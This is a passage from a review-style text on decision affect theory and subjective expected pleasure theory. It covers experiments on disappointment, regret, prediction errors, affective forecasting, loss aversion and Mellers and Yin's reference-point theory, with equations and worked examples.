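A more recent study found the opposite for bad outcomes. Raz, Reggev and Gilead (2024), in *Is It Better to Be Happy or Right?*, ran two experiments with 500 participants in total to test whether people enjoy being right when they have predicted something bad. Dolan (2024), in *Is there any joy in being right about bad outcomes?*, describes the method. Symbols indicated whether to expect a pleasant or an unpleasant picture, and were right 77% of the time. After each picture, participants briefly saw a Chinese character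 and rated how pleasant it was. The researchers assumed that feelings about the picture would carry over to the character.

Participants felt worse after an unpleasant picture they had expected than after one that surprised them. This contradicts both decision affect theory and consistency theories, since having their expectation confirmed did not make participants feel better. One possible reason is that the warning itself was unpleasant. Only the expected unpleasant pictures followed a warning, and feelings about the warning could have carried over to the character, just as feelings about the picture can. The participants also had no prize or test result at stake. Still, the finding shows that expecting something bad does not always make it feel less bad, at least in the first moments.

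*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* distinguishes errors in recognition from errors in predicting rewards, which may help explain why the two theories find support in different experiments. When people try to recognize something, an error only means that their prediction was wrong. An error about a reward can also be good news, because they may have received more than they expected. Consistency theories may therefore suit recognition tasks better than decisions about money or health.

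### Grades and momentary happiness

Villano, Otto and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal dynamics of real-world emotion*, studied how students felt about their grades, which already mattered to them. They texted students in an introductory psychology course before and after the students learned their grades, asking what grade they expected and, repeatedly over several hours, how they felt. The gap between the actual and the expected grade predicted their feelings better than the grade did. Unpleasant feelings about unexpected grades also lasted longer than pleasant ones, according to the University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world*. Decision affect theory cannot represent this difference because it describes how strong a feeling is but not how long it lasts. The study could not control what students expected, and optimistic students may differ from pessimistic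 ones in other ways that affect their moods.

In 2014, Robb Rutledge and colleagues published a model of how such feelings build up over a series of outcomes. Their participants chose repeatedly between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and rated their happiness every two or three rounds. The model predicts happiness after round *t* by adding up the effects of every round *j* so far:

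*H*(*t*) = *w*₀ + Σ *γ*^(*t* − *j*) × [*w*₁*C*(*j*) + *w*₂*E*(*j*) + *w*₃*P*(*j*)]

*C* is the certain amount if the person chose it. If they chose the gamble, *E* is its average payoff and *P* is the prediction error. *w*₀ is the person's baseline happiness, and the other *w* terms are weights. The forgetting factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes recent rounds count for more.

Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, repeated the experiment with 50 people and registered their main analysis in advance. On average, the model explained 54% of the variation in a person's happiness, compared with 47% in the original study. On a happiness scale from 0 to 1, the average weights were 0.14 for certain amounts, 0.06 for the gamble's average payoff and 0.15 for prediction errors. A gamble on €0.40 or nothing has an average payoff of €0.20,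 so winning raises happiness by (0.06 × 0.20) + (0.15 × 0.20) = 0.042, and losing lowers it by 0.018.

A little algebra shows how close this is to decision affect theory. If the gamble pays *x*, the prediction error is *x* − *E*, and the gamble's contribution can be rewritten as:

*w*₂*E* + *w*₃(*x* − *E*) = *w*₂*x* + (*w*₃ − *w*₂)(*x* − *E*)

The first term on the right depends only on what the person received, as utility does, and the second depends on how that compares with what they expected. In the replication, the amount received has a weight of 0.06 and the comparison 0.09. But every gamble had even odds, so the surprise weight was always one half if people believed the stated chances. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people compare outcomes, but it does not test whether less likely outcomes produce stronger feelings.

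The forgetting factor was 0.81 in the replication and 0.61 in the original, so an outcome kept about 35% of its influence after five more rounds in the replication, compared with 8% in the original. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues suspect that earlier rounds mattered more to their participants because the screen usually showed their total earnings.

The replication gave weaker evidence that this model was better than its rivals. Adding a term for regret and relief did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameter, while a term comparing the outcome with the best possible one helped slightly. The original model best described only 26% of the participants. For another 20%, the best model included only the amounts they received, with no prediction error. By contrast, *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* describes a modified version of an earlier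 task in which only prediction errors affected feelings and the outcomes themselves had a negligible effect. How much an outcome's utility affects feelings, apart from any comparison, seems to depend on the task and the person.

Forbes and Bennett reported in the journal *Emotion* that negative prediction errors affected feelings only when the unchosen outcome was hidden. This result is a problem for a theory that simply adds regret to disappointment, and it fits the eye-tracking results from Lyon. But Parr and colleagues found that both prediction errors and the unchosen option affected feelings when people saw both rewards. Seeing the unchosen outcome may weaken disappointment without always removing it. If so, *d* would have to depend on the feedback people receive.

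### Confidence and mixed feelings

Besides judging how likely an outcome is, people can be more or less sure that they made the right choice. *The asymmetric impact of decision-making confidence on regret and relief* (Liu, 2024) studied this with a card game. Each of 98 students saw a number from 0 to 9 and could keep it as their score or add a second, hidden number. If the total went above 9, they scored nothing. After choosing, they rated their confidence from −50 to 50, saw the second number and then rated their regret or relief on a scale of the same length.

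More confident players felt more regret when they turned out to be wrong and less relief when they turned out to be right. The theory would predict this if confident people are more surprised by a mistake and less surprised by a success. But a player who was 50 points more confident felt only about 3.5 points more regret, compared with 17 points less relief. The theory's usual assumption that regret outweighs rejoicing would suggest a larger effect on regret than on relief.

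The first card may explain some of this. Players were least confident when it was a 4 or a 5 and more confident when the choice was obvious. Someone who keeps a 9 avoids an almost certain loss, but the decision is so easy that there is little reason to feel relieved. Liu also cites six studies from 2018 in which people who doubted their decision felt more regret when it turned out badly, because they blamed themselves for going ahead. Doubt can therefore make a bad result less surprising while increasing self-blame, and the equation represents only the effect on surprise.

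Ratings on a single scale can also hide mixed feelings. McGraw and colleagues cite work by Larsen and colleagues (2004), which found that people can feel good and bad at the same time about disappointing wins and relieving losses. In the 1997 experiments, the average rating of 0 for winning $8 and missing $32 could mean that people felt little either way, or that they were both pleased about the $8 and disappointed about missing the $32.

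## From anticipated pleasure to choice

Subjective expected pleasure theory uses decision affect theory to predict choices. It assumes that people facing a gamble imagine how each outcome would feel, given what else could happen and how surprising the outcome would be. They multiply each anticipated feeling by the subjective probability of its outcome and add up the results. They do the same for the other options and choose the one with the largest sum. For a gamble that pays *a* or *b*, the sum is:

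*s*(*a*)*R*(*a*) + *s*(*b*)*R*(*b*)

Here *R* is the feeling that the earlier equations predict. Subjective expected utility has the same form, with *u*(*a*) and *u*(*b*) in place of the feelings.

### How the theory differs from expected utility

Suppose that *a* is the better outcome and that people learn only the result of the gamble they choose. Let elation add *e* to the utility and disappointment subtract *D*, each multiplied by the surprise weight. If the two subjective probabilities add up to one, the surprise weight for *a* is *s*(*b*) and the surprise weight for *b* is *s*(*a*). The linear function *J* does not affect which option comes out ahead, so it can be left out. The gamble's expected pleasure is then:

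*s*(*a*)[*u*(*a*) + *e* × *s*(*b*)] + *s*(*b*)[*u*(*b*) − *D* × *s*(*a*)]

= expected utility − *s*(*a*)*s*(*b*)(*D* − *e*)

If disappointment and elation are equally strong, the last term disappears and the two theories predict the same choices. If disappointment is stronger, every gamble carries a penalty, which is largest when the odds are even. A sure amount has no penalty because no other outcome was possible.

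With *e* at 22 and *D* at 46, winning an even gamble between utilities of 32 and −17 would feel like 32 + (22 × .5) = 43, and losing would feel like −17 − (46 × .5) = −40, for an average of 1.5. The gamble's expected utility is 7.5, so the penalty is 6. Someone choosing between this gamble and a sure utility of 5 would take the gamble under expected utility theory but the sure amount under the pleasure theory.

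Simpler rules use only some of this information. A maximax rule selects the gamble because it offers the best possible feeling. A minimax rule selects the sure amount because it avoids the worst possible feeling. Savage's least-regret rule selects the gamble because someone who gambles can miss out on at most 22 units of utility, compared with 27 for someone who takes the sure amount.

Under complete feedback, the sum also includes regret and rejoicing. The person has to imagine each outcome paired with each possible outcome of the other gamble and weight each pair by its probability. The two theories can then make different predictions even if regret and rejoicing are equally strong.

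### How well the theory predicts choices

Mellers and colleagues first tested the theory in their second 1997 experiment. The same 47 people who rated their feelings about gambles also chose between pairs of them, about three days earlier or later, without seeing the results. The researchers used the fitted equation to calculate each gamble's expected pleasure and predicted that people would choose the gamble with more. The correlation between predictions and choices was .89, compared with .20 for the minimax rule.

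Expected utility could explain most of this success equally well. Once the researchers removed what expected utility could predict, the correlation fell to .26. The formula above shows why the two theories were hard to separate. With the 1997 estimates of 29 for elation and 41 for disappointment, the penalty is between about 2.4 and 3 for every two-outcome gamble in the experiment. Since both gambles in a pair carried nearly the same penalty, the theories could predict different choices only when the gambles' expected utilities were less than about 0.7 apart, on a scale where winning $32 had a utility of 32. Choices between a gamble and a sure amount would have been a better test.

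Later experiments had similar results. *Pleasure, Utility, and Choice* (Mellers, 2004) reports correlations of .66 to .86 across five gambling studies, averaging .74. In the 1999 article by Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov, removing the effect of expected utility left correlations between .03 and .64. Anticipated feelings therefore added a good deal beyond expected utility in some conditions and almost nothing in others.

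These figures describe groups. When Mellers fitted the theory to each of 74 people separately, the median correlation between predicted and actual choices was .34 under partial feedback and .38 under complete feedback. Nearly everyone's correlation was reliably above zero, but the theory mispredicted many individual choices.

The theory also depends on ratings of feelings, since Mellers, Schwartz and Ritov could not get stable estimates by fitting it to choices alone. One reason may be that, in the formula, choices under partial feedback depend on the difference between *D* and *e*, so many pairs of values fit the choices equally well. Even when the theory predicts choices successfully, people may not be consulting their feelings when they choose.

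Mellers describes more direct evidence. Schwartz, Mellers and Metzger asked people to choose between gambles, then told them to choose again and either maximize their pleasure or minimize their displeasure. People followed the instructions imperfectly but changed their choices in the right direction, so they must have had some idea of how the gambles would make them feel.

Mellers could run only a weak test outside the laboratory. She asked students taking a course, clients of a weight-loss program and women waiting for pregnancy test results how likely each possible outcome was and how they would feel about it. Most people's expected pleasure was above zero, as the theory predicts for an option someone has chosen. But everyone in each group had already made the same choice and nobody rated the alternatives, so the results do not show that people expected to feel better than they would have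 with another option.

### Whether people foresee their feelings

People could choose by anticipated pleasure and still be wrong about what will please them. In the fourth experiment of the 1999 article, the feelings people expected about gambles correlated .98 and .96 with the feelings they later reported. However, people failed to foresee the effect of surprise, much like the bowlers in Coughlan and Connolly's study. Someone who ignores surprise when choosing will not apply the weights that produce the penalty above.

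Forecasts about grades were also fairly accurate. Mellers had undergraduates predict their grade in introductory psychology at the start of a quarter and say how they would feel about every possible grade. When she asked them the next quarter how they felt about the grade they got, their answers were close to their forecasts. Dieters' forecasts were less accurate. They expected to feel worse about gaining weight, or failing to lose any, than they did a week later. Mellers suggests that they may have exaggerated on purpose to motivate themselves.

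Mellers's 2004 chapter describes the women's forecasts in the pregnancy study as accurate, but Wilson and Gilbert (2005) list women who received unwanted results among those who had overestimated how unhappy they would be. Wilson and Gilbert found the same error in professors denied tenure and in people whose relationships had ended.

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006), in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, tested whether people make this mistake about money. They gave 51 students $5 each and told them a coin toss would either win them another $5 or cost them $3. The students predicted that losing $3 would affect their mood more than winning $5. But those who lost felt better than they had predicted, both right away and ten minutes later, while those who won felt about as good as they had expected.

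The students' thoughts help explain the error. Of those who lost the toss, 42% had predicted that they would think about the $2 they had still gained, and 75% mentioned it afterward. Before the toss, 63% had predicted that they would feel disappointed, but 29% mentioned disappointment afterward. These percentages come from only 12 people. The $5 gift also gave losers an easy consolation that they would not have had after losing their own money. In terms of decision affect theory, the losers seem to have switched from comparing the result with winning $5 to comparing it with having no money.

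A separate group of 21 students was willing to risk an average of only $1.86 for an even chance of winning $5, and 16 of them refused to risk $3. If they refused because they overestimated the pain of losing, they gave up a favorable bet to avoid pain they mostly would not have felt. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) also conclude from earlier studies that how happy people feel after gains and losses is unrelated to how strongly they avoid losses when choosing.

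People can also make a bad result hurt less by changing what they expect. Mellers describes a study in which college students estimated their starting salaries at the beginning and end of a spring term. Only seniors about to look for work lowered their estimates. After a bad result, people may persuade themselves that it was always likely. Decision affect theory explains why these shifts would help, but subjective expected pleasure theory does not explain the shifts themselves, because it takes subjective probabilities as given.

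### Feelings at the moment of choice

In *Models of affective decision-making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) used people's ratings of their feelings to predict their choices between gambles and sure amounts. Their model predicted these choices better than models based on monetary value. People rated their feelings about losses and gains as about equally strong, but gave feelings about losses more weight when they chose. If so, subjective expected pleasure theory is incomplete, because it weights each feeling only by its probability.

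People's choices may depend on how they feel while deciding, such as being afraid to gamble, as well as on how they expect to feel later. Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues (2024) measured both in *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?* In one of their two studies, 311 American adults chose between sure amounts and gambles on imaginary sums of up to $400. They rated how they felt at that moment about choosing each option and how they expected to feel about its outcomes.

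Both kinds of feeling helped explain why the amounts affected choices, but present feelings explained more. Participants gave these ratings after each decision, so some may have reported feeling good about an option because they had just picked it. This problem affects both kinds of rating, though, and does not obviously explain why present feelings did better.

### When pain outweighs pleasure

Under partial feedback, whether the pleasure theory makes distinct predictions depends on whether disappointment outweighs elation. Studies that ask people to rate gains and losses have produced mixed results, partly because of how they ask. In an experiment in *Comparing Gains and Losses* (McGraw, Larsen and colleagues, 2010), people rated winning and losing $200 about equally strongly on a scale from bad to good, but when asked directly which feeling would be more intense, most said the loss. The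 researchers argued that on such a scale people judge losses against other losses and gains against other gains, so a point on one side may not represent the same intensity as a point on the other.

In *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021) offered another explanation, which was that researchers had assumed people start from a neutral feeling. In an earlier study by two of them, 151 people rated their current mood at an average of 1.34 on a scale from −5 to 5. On average, they expected to feel 4.26 after winning $200 and −3.54 after losing it. The expected feeling about the win is further from zero, but the loss is the larger change from people's starting mood, a drop of 4.88 points compared with a rise of 2.92.

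If the starting point matters, the asymmetry should change when it does. Mellers, Yin and Berman asked people to imagine that they had to move to a new city, where their commute would become 20 minutes longer or shorter. The average ratings were:

| Current commute | Feeling now | 20 minutes longer | 20 minutes shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1.46 | −2.78 | 3.68 |
| 40 minutes | −1.43 | −3.45 | 2.31 |

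For people with the short commute, the change for the worse was larger (4.24 points compared with 2.22). For people with the long commute, the improvement was larger (3.74 compared with 2.02). Salaries, winter temperatures and city safety showed the same reversal. The researchers call the second pattern gain seeking. In the pleasure theory, it would mean that *e* is larger than *D*, which turns the penalty on gambles into a bonus. Swapping the two values in the earlier example would make the gamble worth 13.5 instead of 1.5.

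The scale may account for some of the reversal, because people who start near the bottom have little room to report feeling worse. The researchers replied that the average ratings did not reach the ends of the scale, but an average can stay above −5 even when many people choose −5. They also found that the reversal disappeared when they asked people to compare the two changes directly. Of those who imagined a 40-minute commute, 82% said a longer commute would provoke the stronger emotion. The researchers had no explanation for why the two methods gave different results.

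They also ran markets in which people bought and sold candy or pens and rated how they would feel about trading at different prices. People felt mildly good about trading at the price they had offered, and a worse price changed their feelings more than a price that was better by the same amount. This held for sellers in all three markets and for buyers in two. The pattern fits the idea that losses weigh more when people start from something pleasant.

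### Reference-point theory

In *Reference-Point Theory*, Mellers and Yin (2023) applied this idea to choices between a gamble and a sure thing. They proposed that people judge the gamble's outcomes against the sure thing. How people feel about the sure thing helps predict whether losses or gains will affect them more.

Consider a choice between $500 for sure and an even chance of $250 or $750. Mellers and Yin would ask how the person would feel about the $500, the gamble itself and each of its outcomes. Suppose the answers are 2 for $500, 0.4 for the gamble, −2 for $250 and 4 for $750. Dropping from $500 to $250 costs this person 4 points of feeling, and rising to $750 adds only 2, so they are loss averse. Their beliefs come from treating the feeling about the gamble as a weighted average of the feelings about its outcomes. If *w* is the weight on the worse outcome, then:

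*w* = (0.4 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = .6

The worse outcome has a weight of .6, although its stated chance is .5, which counts as pessimism in the theory. The person should take the $500, because they feel better about it than about the gamble. Someone else might refuse the gamble only because they are pessimistic, or only because they are loss averse. Subjective expected pleasure theory also uses a weighted average of feelings, but it derives the feelings from utilities, comparisons and surprise, whereas reference-point theory takes them directly from ratings.

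Mellers and Yin tested the theory on three imaginary choices. In the first, people chose between two jobs. One had a known salary, commute, climate or level of safety, and the other might be better or worse. The second was Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, in which one program saves 200 of 600 people for sure and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Half the participants saw the same results described as deaths. The third was a fair bet with stakes between $5 and $500.

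| Choice | Participants | Reference-point theory correct | Prospect theory correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 776 | 85% | 74% |
| Disease problem | 630 | 83% | 73% |
| Fair bets | 1,200 | 78% | 59% |

The comparison gives reference-point theory an advantage, because Mellers and Yin used each person's own ratings to predict that person's choice, while their version of prospect theory had to predict the same choice for everyone who saw the same kind of problem. In the job and betting studies, people also chose before they rated their feelings, so they may have adjusted the ratings to justify their choice. The percentages are better evidence that feelings and choices agree than that the feelings caused the choices.

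How people felt about the starting point, the sure job, is more informative. Among those who felt good about it, 84% were loss averse and 80% chose it. Among those who felt bad about it, only 13% were loss averse, but 56% still chose it. Mellers and Yin's measure of beliefs can explain this, since many of these people gave extra weight to the risky job's worse outcome. In the disease problem, 70% felt good about saving 200 people, while 79% felt bad about losing 400, although the two descriptions mean the same thing. People's feelings about a sure option can therefore depend on its wording, which a fixed ratio of disappointment to elation would not capture.

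Mellers and Yin acknowledge that prospect theory could fit much of the evidence if it allowed the reference point to move and people to differ in how they weight probabilities. Their theory covers only choices between a sure thing and a gamble with two outcomes, and decisions about whether to accept a fair bet, so it does not replace subjective expected pleasure theory for choices between two gambles.

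### Looking for regret, and choosing to avoid it

Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, found that people often seek information that could only disappoint them, which they would avoid if they always chose what they expected to feel best. In their game, 38 people decided how many times to pump up a balloon. More pumps earned more points, but if the balloon passed a hidden, random limit, it burst and the player earned nothing. After each round, players could find out the limit by waiting up to six seconds.

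Players chose to look at the limit on 52% of the rounds they had won, and they almost always learned that they could have won more. On average they felt slightly worse after looking (−0.42 on a scale from −10 to 10) and slightly better after not looking (0.47). The more they had missed, the worse they felt. They looked less often after a burst (40% of rounds), when the limit could not show a missed chance to pump more.

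Subjective expected pleasure theory can explain this only if players did not foresee the bad feeling or if satisfying their curiosity was pleasant enough to outweigh it. The theory has no term for curiosity. Players also pumped slightly more after seeing a larger missed opportunity, even though the next balloon's limit was random. Some may have been trying to learn the typical limit, but the points did not affect their pay.

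The last result raises the question of whether regret should influence decisions. The decision analyst Ronald Howard argued that regret has no place in a rational choice. Loomes and Sugden disagreed, as did the psychologist Jonathan Baron. They argued that if people will feel regret, it is a consequence of the decision and should be taken into account. As Mellers notes, critics can reply that regret is often brief and distracts people from their long-term plans.

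Loomes, Sugden and Baron have the better argument when people foresee their regret accurately and the regret lasts long enough to matter. Their argument is weaker when someone refuses a good bet because they overestimate how much a loss will hurt, and weaker still when the decision affects someone else. In Ritov and Baron's vaccination study, a woman who refused a vaccine to avoid regret would have spared her own feelings by exposing her child to the greater danger.
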